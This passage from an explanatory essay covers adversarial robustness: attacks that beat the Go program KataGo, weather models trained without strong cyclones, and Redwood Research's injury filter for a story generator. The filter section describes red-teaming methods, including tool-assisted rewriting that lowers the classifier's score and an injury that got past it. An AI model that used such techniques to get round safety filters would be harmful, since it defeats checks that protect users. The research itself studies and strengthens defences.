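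The shortcut persists because it rarely causes errors that training could correct. Wu estimates that it gives the right answer on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and many of the remaining rings are safe anyway. Self-play probably makes this worse because both sides use the same network, so neither is likely to attack a group that both rate as safe. The version of KataGo that lost to the attacker had trained on about 57 million games.

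A couple of years earlier, Wu had tested two other programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and found that they also misjudged positions with rings. But nobody had shown that an opponent could produce such a position in game after game.

### Searching for a way to win

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker much as Wu had trained KataGo, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position and read the output, but they didn't use its weights. Since the attacker began with random play, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later to one that searched more.

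A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first and simpler attack induced KataGo, playing without search, to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. Finding this attack took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor. The researchers then added a hand-written rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they looked for an attack on the patched program in the same way, they found the cyclic attack.

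The cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days and about a million games to train, using 10% to 14% of the computing that went into KataGo, depending on the estimate. It won every game against KataGo playing without search, 97% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move. At that last setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. KataGo also chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost, even when given a billion visits to find a saving move.

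Without further training, the attacker won 6% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and copied its strategy without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on a public Go server, and won again after giving it nine free stones at the start. Other players have since used the attack on several more programs. Independent teams had built programs with the same weakness, much as Littlewood would expect if some inputs are harder than others.

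### Three defences

Wu began retraining KataGo in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of his defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025 and shares several authors with the first paper. The table shows how often attackers beat each defended network and how many visits per move the defender used. Except in the last row, the defender had trained against the known attacker or on positions from that attacker's games. The last column compares the total computing used for the new attacker, including the earlier attackers it was built from, with the computing used for the defender.

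| Defended network | Known attacker wins | New attacker wins | New attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% at 1,600 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and retraining | about 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

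**Hand-built positions.** Wu spent hours choosing positions from the attacker's games and adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with a different number of liberties. At first about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players reported other kinds of ring. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained versions of KataGo, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the May 2023 network.

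Tseng and colleagues trained a new ring attacker against the December 2023 network, which had received a full year of this training. The attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, with 13% of the defender's compute. They also trained another attacker, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, in the hope that it would find a different attack.

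It found the "gift" attack, which exploits superko, Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position. The attacker sets up a corner of the board where KataGo needlessly offers it two stones. Normally KataGo could take one stone back at once, but here the recapture would repeat an earlier position, so it is illegal, and an attacking group that was effectively dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids. The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with 6% of the defender's compute. It did much worse when KataGo searched more, because the trap is only a few moves deep.

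In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training data. By May the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older ring attacker to the May network. After 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network, the adapted attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a larger, oblong ring. It also beat older KataGo networks, including the one from December 2023, so the February retraining probably left an existing weakness in place rather than creating a new one.

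**Repeated rounds.** Because each repair may leave other weaknesses, Tseng and colleagues repeated the search and repair for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender learned quickly, and in every round it came to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. The final defender also beat all the attackers from earlier rounds.

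The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, still beat the defender in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Every attacker in the series used a ring, but the attackers varied its size, its position and, above all, the shape of the small group inside it. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against them all, but the defender had to learn them more or less separately. The ninth attacker also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against.

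The researchers also trained two attackers without using the intermediate defenders, which an outsider would not have. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, with 5% and 9% of the defender's compute, but only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits.

**A different architecture.** KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that this might encourage the network to judge groups locally, in a way that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They trained it only on its own games. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

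The original attacker had never played this program before and won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Since that attacker loses to human amateurs, even a few wins suggest a shared weakness. After a further 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also constructed a position on an 11-by-11 board in which black was winning. The transformer estimated white's chance of winning at 80%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%.

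As the table shows, the attack took 467% as much compute as training its target. Most of that compute went into training the original attacker, and the percentage is high partly because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training. The further training alone took 73% as much compute as training the transformer. The experiment is good evidence that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, but weaker evidence about how a transformer with KataGo's resources would perform. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

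A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better against known attacks. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that the cyclic attack succeeds against this network far less often than the 70% measured for the comparison network. According to Tseng and colleagues, however, the test used positions from the original attacker's games. Like KataGo's results before anyone trained a new attacker against it, this result shows only how the network handles a known attack.

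### Retesting on known failures and searching afresh

The May 2023 network played 400 games against the original attacker without a loss. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its chance of losing to that attacker is 0.75%. This bound applies only to games against the original attacker, so it is consistent with the network's 47% loss rate against the retrained one. Ten thousand more games against the original attacker would have tightened the bound but provided no evidence about the next attacker.

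A retest on known failures can still show whether new training data had any effect and whether a later version has lost the improvement. But to find out whether a weakness is gone, developers need to search for it again with a method that can adapt to the repaired system. In each of the three Go attempts, the retest found almost no failures, but the new search found a way to win around half the games or more at 4,096 visits.

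A new search that finds nothing can also mislead, because developers may have stopped it too early. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against their own defenders when those defenders used 16 visits or more. If the researchers had stopped after the eighth round, they could have reported that the defence was working. But the ninth attacker, which they trained for longer, succeeded against its own defender and all the earlier ones, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the unsuccessful attackers had got stuck improving the first strategy that partly worked. The original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that beat KataGo even when KataGo used a lot of search.

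KataGo's training data contained a steady supply of ring positions after December 2022, but the way the network generalised suggests that there were many kinds of ring and the data covered only some. Counting the ring positions in the data would not have revealed this gap either, because a person would count them all as a single kind of input.

Added examples seem to work better when a weakness has a limited number of variants. KataGo once played badly in a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Wu added a large collection of its variations to the training data, and Wang and colleagues describe the problem as solved. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without that collection, and it lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the same opening. When Li agreed to avoid the opening, the transformer won. Two games are weak evidence, but they are consistent with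 the added positions being what fixed KataGo's play. An opening starts from an empty board, so its main lines can be collected, whereas a ring can form almost anywhere with almost anything inside it.

### What the defences achieved

The defended programs are harder to beat. Against the undefended KataGo, an attacker trained from scratch reached a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues extended the trend of their later training run by eye and guessed that passing 90% against the May 2023 network might take about 10,000 GPU-days. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments, likewise reports that new attacks need more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo. This is a real improvement against an attacker with a fixed amount of computing, even though the weakness remains.

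The size of the improvement is uncertain. The guess of 10,000 GPU-days assumes that the attacker keeps refining one strategy. A year later, Tseng and colleagues' oblong-ring attacker won 75% of games against a KataGo network with nearly five times as much of the special training, after 3,671 GPU-days in total. The benefit also depends on how much the defender searches. Against the nine-round defender at 256 visits, one of the outside attackers was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. The same attacker made little progress against the defender at 4,096 visits, where the original had succeeded easily.

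Training made the nine-round defender somewhat weaker at ordinary play. It lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it remained well above human level. Wu used a much smaller share of special games, partly to protect KataGo's normal play.

Over the nine rounds, training the defender to resist attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers to find them took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and that the main thing missing is a faster way to find attacks. They also propose training against a varied population of opponents, since a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions where it is weak.

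KataGo began releasing larger networks in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software would have needed reworking. KataGo's training site announced another very strong large model in April 2026, and the project began using it for self-play. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes to KataGo's May release, lists experimental support for training transformers but no repair for rings. That omission is weak evidence, because Wu's repairs have gone into the training data, not the program the notes describe. The newer networks may well handle rings better. Testing this would require training new attackers against them, since wins over the attackers of 2023 and 2024 would not be enough.

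### How far the result applies outside Go

In several respects, Go should be an easy game to defend. Its rules are exact, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. The computer scores every game, so every loss is detected, whereas hospitals had no routine way to count the sepsis alarm's misses. KataGo was also far better than any human at ordinary play before anyone tried to make it robust. Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will be even harder to achieve in open-ended uses.

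I think that inference is only partly right, because the same features help the attacker. A program can play a million games against an exact copy of KataGo and learn from every loss. An outsider who cannot copy a system, or who can try only a few inputs before someone notices, has a much harder search. But developers may have to search under similar limits. If simulation is slow or inaccurate, or if a person has to judge each output, they may find fewer weaknesses and have less reason to trust a search that finds none.

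As with any adversarial search, the win rates don't measure how often the program fails in ordinary use, because ordinary opponents aren't trying to reach the flaw. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited KataGo's weakness during three years of use by players. Nobody is searching for patients that a sepsis alarm will miss, so a hospital mainly needs to know how often difficult cases arrive.

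Rarity protects a system much less when somebody gains from its failure. Before the attack became public, a large, endangered ring would hardly ever have appeared in a Go program's games on a public server. After Pelrine learned the strategy, he could build one whenever he chose, and he beat the strongest program there in 14 of 15 games, although the program itself had not changed.

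## Weather models trained without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data, then tested the model on storms like those they had removed. This meant they knew what the data lacked, whereas David Wu could not know which kinds of ring were still missing when he added ring positions to KataGo's training data. Tropical cyclones include hurricanes and typhoons, and meteorologists grade them by wind speed from Category 1 to Category 5. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

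Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. A learned weather model is trained on examples of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes 20 variables describing the atmosphere on a global grid, such as wind and pressure, and predicts their values six hours later. The training labels are ERA5's values for that later time. For a five-day forecast, the program runs the network 20 times, using each prediction as the next input.

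### Forecasts for the strongest storms

Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every sample from the 1979 to 2015 ERA5 data in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly means every sample with a storm of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, which might by itself make a model worse, so they also made a control set by removing the same amount of data at random, with the same mix of seasons, while keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets left out the strong storms of only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of FourCastNet, starting from different random weights, on each of these four sets and on the full data, for a total of 25 models.

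The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5. For each storm, the researchers ran every model from 51 slightly different starting conditions. One of the storms was Hurricane Lee (2023), whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. The models trained on the full data or the control set forecast this strengthening about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 hurricane, with no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

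The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the models trained without strong storms did fairly well for about a day. Then the predicted storm almost stopped strengthening as it approached 988 hPa, the limit of their tropical training data. When a forecast began after the storm had passed that limit, the models predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. The control models did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller amount of data did not cause these failures.

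### Which examples have to be present

The data without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms in the middle latitudes often get that low. These examples did not help the model forecast strong tropical storms, because the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat released by condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Midlatitude storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and very low pressure at the centre often occurs with light winds. Counting low-pressure samples would therefore have overstated how well the data covered strong tropical storms.

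Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The models trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast strengthening for all 13 test storms there and, on three, did about as well as the models trained on everything. The models trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in the Atlantic than those trained without strong storms anywhere. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because a network could have used the location implicit in its inputs to tie its predictions to one ocean.

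The Western Pacific test is harder than the North Atlantic one because Western Pacific storms made up about half of the data removed in the worldwide test, while North Atlantic storms made up only about 9%. The North Atlantic test therefore shows that training on strong storms can improve forecasts in distant basins, but it doesn't show how few storms would be enough. Models trained without one basin's strong storms still did worse than those trained on everything, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

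The physical process seems to matter more than the place or the value of a single variable when deciding what data to collect. A dataset with no Category 5 storms near a particular coast may still be adequate for that coast if it has enough storms of the same kind from elsewhere.

The models trained on all the data forecast Category 5 storms far better than those trained without strong storms, but their forecasts were no more physically consistent. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds of a real cyclone nearly balance its pressure differences. Both groups of models broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre. Failure to learn this physics therefore does not seem to explain the poorer forecasts, and building the balance into training may not make up for missing examples.

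### Models that a test set cannot tell apart

Sun and colleagues found that models trained with and without strong storms scored nearly the same on ordinary measures of accuracy, both over the whole globe and over the tropics. The two groups also did about equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms and predicted the paths of cyclones equally well.

The failure barely changes a model's global average error because cyclones cover so little of the map. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. If the error at those points starts out equal to the global average and then doubles, the global average rises by only 0.5%. The same doubling in Category 5 storms alone would raise it far less, because they cover far fewer points.

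D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described a general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use. They found examples in medical imaging, language processing and other fields, including models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The training data determine what a model does on similar inputs, but on other inputs, models with the same test score can behave in many different ways. Developers get one of these behaviours more or less by accident.

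The cyclone experiment differs slightly because its model versions had different training data. But a developer who had only the ordinary scores would likewise have no reason to prefer the models that could forecast a Category 5 storm. A larger test set drawn from ordinary weather would not help much, so the developer would need a separate score for strong storms.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

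FourCastNet is an early model, and the researchers chose it partly because it took little compute to train. Others have tested whether newer models have similar trouble by looking at weather that broke records after training ended. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each place and calendar month, as the records to beat. In the data for 2020, they found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, many of them neighbouring points in the same event. They compared three learned models with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models mostly had smaller errors across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every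 lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and the further a value went past the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. The three learned models each give a single forecast, and developers usually train such models to minimise squared or absolute error, which pulls the forecast towards the middle of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C. A model that has the probabilities exactly right will therefore still miss the record when the high reaches 42°C. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can reach 42°C. The bias that grows with the margin is also weaker evidence than it seems.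 *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an ideal forecast of the average would have a growing bias if researchers selected increasingly extreme outcomes.

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread indicates how likely each outcome is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one for 2022. Depending on the lead time, ECMWF's ensemble missed 39% to 45% of heat records, meaning that every forecast in it was too cool. WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind model, missed 9% to 17%. After standard statistical corrections, ECMWF's ensemble missed 9% to 16%, but its probabilities for record heat were still less accurate. The gap was smaller against weather station readings, where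 the learned ensembles missed about half of the records and ECMWF's missed 62% to 63%.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles and found that they mostly did better than ECMWF's ensemble on record heat and cold, with mixed results for wind. In two-day forecasts of record heat, WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than ECMWF's ensemble, but about 99% of this gain came from giving lower probabilities to records that did not happen. That is useful to forecasters, but it is different from better predicting the records that did happen. For cold far beyond the old record, however, all four learned ensembles did better in the cases where such cold occurred. The most extreme heat threshold left only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

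These results also depend on which dataset is used to identify records and measure errors. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with the starting conditions of ECMWF's own forecasts, which are another estimate of the actual weather. One dataset contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 cases were in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison of single forecasts, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records when judged against ERA5, but larger errors when judged against the other dataset. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with both datasets. The evidence for a structural problem is therefore weak for temperature and somewhat stronger for wind.

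A local record is a much milder test than the cyclone experiment, so none of this contradicts that experiment. A temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid, and a model trained on global data has examples of it. In April 2024 Dubai had more rain than ever before in its records, and the learned model GraphCast forecast it well. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied that storm in a separate paper, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025). They distinguish extrapolation to stronger events from "translocation", in which a model applies examples from one region to another. Success on local records may come mostly from translocation, as it did in the basin experiments. The models trained without any strong tropical storms had no suitable examples from any region to apply.

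### Why hurricane forecasts can still be very good

The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through early September the model had predicted the paths of 2026 storms better than the center's own forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and had predicted storm strength about as well. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model gives up to an extra day of warning. Some other learned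 models have not done as well (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

Much of this success is in predicting paths. Winds across a large region steer a cyclone, and such winds are common in the training data even when it contains few or no strong cyclones. FourCastNet could predict the paths of Category 5 storms after training on data with no strong storms. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that learned models are consistently good at predicting cyclone tracks but weaker on intensity.

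Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, it gave better probabilities for the storm's location than ECMWF's ensemble did. It was also better at placing the strongest winds, but it tended to underestimate their speed. This may be partly because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Later training on ECMWF's operational data did not remove the bias. Adding more storms from ERA5 would not correct it, because their recorded peak winds would also be too low.

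Models in operation also have strong storms in their training data, unlike the versions of FourCastNet that were deliberately trained without them. Isaias made landfall as a Category 2 hurricane, and decades of weather records contain many hurricanes of that strength. A model would face the gray swan problem only in a storm stronger than any in its data, and most seasons may not include one. A season without such a storm gives the model no chance to fail in this way, however many ordinary hurricanes it forecasts well.

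### Removing data as a test

Most developers who add data to fix a rare failure see too few new failures to measure the result. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models trained with and without strong storms. Both training sets had the same amount of data, so the difference in the models' performance measures what the strong storms contributed. All the test storms occurred after the training period, so the improvement cannot come from training on the test cases. Twenty test storms were enough to show the effect because the models trained without strong storms failed so consistently.

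This is good evidence that real examples of strong storms improve forecasts of later ones, but it does not show that artificial examples would work as well. Sun and colleagues suggest generating strong storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data, though the storms would have to fit realistically into the surrounding weather. The common remedy of giving rare examples more weight during training cannot help if the training data contains none.

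The experiment also does not establish how a model trained on all available storms would handle one stronger than any of them. The researchers removed storms of Category 3 and above from the training data and tested on Category 5, so the test storms were much stronger than any in training. The next record storm might be only slightly stronger than the last, and a model might forecast it well. The experiment does not measure how often a model would fail in use either, since that also depends on how often such storms occur.

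Removing the storms from the training data takes a lot of computation because the researchers have to retrain the model from random weights. A model that has already trained on the storms may retain their effect even after further training without them. Training one copy of FourCastNet took about seven days on four A100 graphics processors, so the 25 copies needed roughly 700 GPU-days. Sun and colleagues expect other learned weather models to have the same weakness because they train in much the same way, but repeating the experiment on larger models would take considerably more computation.

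The method also requires a reliable way to find the examples to remove. A pressure threshold identifies strong storms fairly well, but it would be much harder to remove every misleading argument, for example, from a collection of text. Any that remained could make the model look less dependent on such examples than it is.

Above all, someone has to think of a gap before testing for it. Sun and colleagues tested strong cyclones because meteorologists already worried about them. A Good-Turing estimate may indicate that some kinds of input are still missing, but not which ones to test.

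Long climate simulations offer a partial alternative. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) describes training a model on 36 consecutive years, about the length of the ERA5 record, from a 1,000-year simulation. The researchers then compare the heat extremes the model generates with those in 660 other years withheld from training, and repeat this with six different 36-year periods. Chance determines which extremes each period lacks, so nobody has to choose them. However, the researchers still have to decide to look at heat, and the comparison cannot reveal a kind of weather that the simulation never produces.

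## A text filter trained on its own failures

Sun and colleagues knew what their training data lacked because they had removed it, but most developers have to find the gaps. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried to find them by paying people to defeat a filter, then retraining the filter on whatever they got past it. The filter had to stop a story-writing program from adding a sentence in which a character gets hurt. The researchers used such sentences, which harm nobody, as a stand-in for failures that must not happen even once. Ordinary readers could recognise most of these sentences, but no program could do so reliably, so people had to label every example.

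### The data and the three rounds of attack

The program took three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and generated a fourth with GPT-Neo, a language model the team had trained further on fan fiction. The filter was a smaller language model, with 304 million parameters, that the team trained as a classifier. It used all four sentences to score, from 0 to 1, how likely the last one was to introduce an injury. If the score was too high, the program discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

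For the baseline classifier, contractors labelled 166,210 snippets as injurious, not injurious or unsure. Each snippet consisted of three sentences and a continuation. Injuries are rare in randomly chosen passages, so the team favoured passages likely to lead to one, which raised the share of injurious snippets to 10%. The team counted "unsure" as injurious in training to make the filter cautious.

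In the first round of attack, contractors wrote snippets with only the classifier's score to help them. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. This added 1,492 training examples. In the second round, GPT-3, a much larger language model, reworded those examples. The team kept the versions that the classifier still accepted and had people label them, which is faster than writing new ones. This added 12,514 examples, 21% of them injurious.

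In the third round, contractors started from an injurious snippet and rewrote it using a software tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower it. The rewritten snippet still had to include the injury. The contractors produced 4,904 training examples. Partway through the first and third rounds, the team retrained the classifier and had the contractors attack the new version.

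To compare the rounds, the researchers trained four classifiers, each with one more round of attack examples than the last. They removed one ordinary snippet for every attack example they added, so all four had 166,210 training examples. About 11% of the final classifier's data came from attacks. Any difference between the four should therefore come from the kind of data, not the amount.

### Setting the threshold without spoiling the stories

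A filter that blocks every sentence never lets an injury through, so the team also measured how much filtering reduced the quality of the text. They showed contractors pairs of continuations from the unfiltered program and asked which was better. From the answers, they estimated how often readers would prefer filtered text to unfiltered text at each possible threshold, counting a tie as half. A result of 50% would mean no loss of quality. For each classifier, they chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% lower bound on this figure stayed above 48%.

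The resulting thresholds were strict, between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the program discarded any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a one in 500 chance of describing an injury. This blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets, and between 50% and 60% of the sentences proposed in actual use. Yet when contractors compared filtered and unfiltered continuations of 5,000 new prompts, they preferred the filtered ones between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time.

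The filter could be strict with little loss of quality because a story can go in many directions. In his interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan contrasted this with Go, where a player has to steer towards a win. Ziegler, who led the project, agreed that a filter for a task with less freedom probably couldn't be as strict without losing more quality.

### Misses on randomly drawn text

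For the main test, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without favouring passages likely to contain injuries. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injurious snippets, or 2.4%.

| Training data | Injurious snippets missed | Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered sentences (95% interval) | Harmless snippets blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 25.5% |
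| Unaided attacks added | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) | 27.0% |
| Paraphrases added | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) | 27.8% |
| Tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) | 24.5% |

The third column gives more weight to prompts that often lead to injuries, so it differs from the number of misses divided by the number of accepted snippets. For these prompts, the program has to draw many sentences before the filter accepts one, and each draw is another chance for a mistake. To set the weights, the researchers used 100 extra continuations per prompt to estimate how often the filter would accept one. They warn that the intervals are probably too narrow, since the sample could by chance leave out a few missed snippets with high weights.

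Filtering reduced the rate of injuries from 2.4% to about 0.003%, a factor of roughly 800. But the baseline classifier achieved this before any adversarial training, mainly because its threshold was strict. The best and worst classifiers differed by one miss in 100,000 snippets.

At this point random sampling could hardly show further progress. By the earlier before-and-after calculation, detecting a halving of the failure rate requires about 46 failures from the old version. At two misses per 100,000 snippets, the team would have had to label about 2.3 million snippets, 23 times as many as it did. The team could have used one set for all the classifiers, and a smaller set might have been enough if the new version missed only snippets that the old one also missed, but the labelling job would still have been very large.

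The labels would also have had to be almost perfect. The baseline classifier accepted about 73,000 of the snippets people had labelled harmless. If the labellers had overlooked an injury in only one in 10,000 of those, the classifier would have missed about seven injuries in addition to the two the team counted.

Because failures were so rare at the strict threshold, the researchers also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where each one missed many more injuries. They saw no meaningful difference. This is better evidence that the attack examples did little to improve performance on ordinary text than the comparison of two misses with three. It can't rule out a difference among the very rare failures that remain at the strict threshold.

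The sample was also narrower than the team had intended. Because of an early mistake with an alphabetical list, GPT-Neo had trained mostly on stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler told Filan that the results might therefore cover only a particular kind of injury.

### How long it took to find a new failure

Random text contained too few failures, so the researchers also tested the classifiers on attacks. Contractors used the rewriting tool to attack all four classifiers at the strict thresholds, which produced 1,584 rewrites for testing. The researchers then ran each classifier on the rewrites aimed at the others. Later classifiers missed a smaller share. The final one blocked most of the rewrites aimed at earlier versions, but the rewrites aimed at it worked nearly as well on those versions. Ziegler and colleagues infer that most of its remaining failures already existed in earlier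 versions and were not caused by the retraining.

The second measure is the average time contractors took to find a new failure. It matters more because Go programs had also resisted known attackers and then lost to new ones. The table gives the results with 95% intervals.

| Classifier attacked | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
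| Final | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

In the main tool-assisted comparison, the contractors switched between classifiers in a random order from day to day and didn't know which one they were attacking, so it is unlikely that the better searchers happened to get the easier classifier. The final version was about twice as hard to defeat for these people using these methods.

In the same table, searchers using the tool took only six minutes longer to find a failure in the final classifier than searchers without it took to find one in the baseline, so the tool offset most of the gain from retraining.

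A search time of 26 minutes can't be converted into a failure rate. Retraining doubled the search time but had no detectable effect on the filter's performance on random text. The contractors could write any continuation they liked, including ones that GPT-Neo would almost never produce, and they stopped at the first one that fooled the filter. A failure that takes half an hour to construct might turn up once in 100,000 ordinary stories or once in a billion. The researchers would need to know how often GPT-Neo produces sentences of that kind to tell which.

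Average search time also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. One researcher rated ten rewrites per classifier from 1 to 10 for how severe and unmistakable the injury was, without knowing which classifier each rewrite had got past. The rewrites that got past the more heavily trained classifiers were somewhat milder. In the worst of the ten for the baseline, a character has lost his only remaining hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implies that someone's father had died earlier.

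But a researcher on the team still found a much worse failure, using the tool to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), which Ziegler posted under his username, reports that finding this example took about 40 minutes. The researcher was looking for a blatant injury, whereas the contractors had been trying to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, which led them towards borderline cases.

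### Disagreement over what counts as a failure

Only four different snippets in the random test set got past any of the four classifiers, and the researchers reread each one. They judged one to be clearly injurious. Another revealed that someone had probably died long ago. It counted because the team's definition of injury included a first mention of somebody who had died in the past, though the researchers called it far from a direct description of injury. The other two were ambiguous. In one, a character remarks that a man hadn't looked well when they last met, which could mean that he was injured, ill or drunk.

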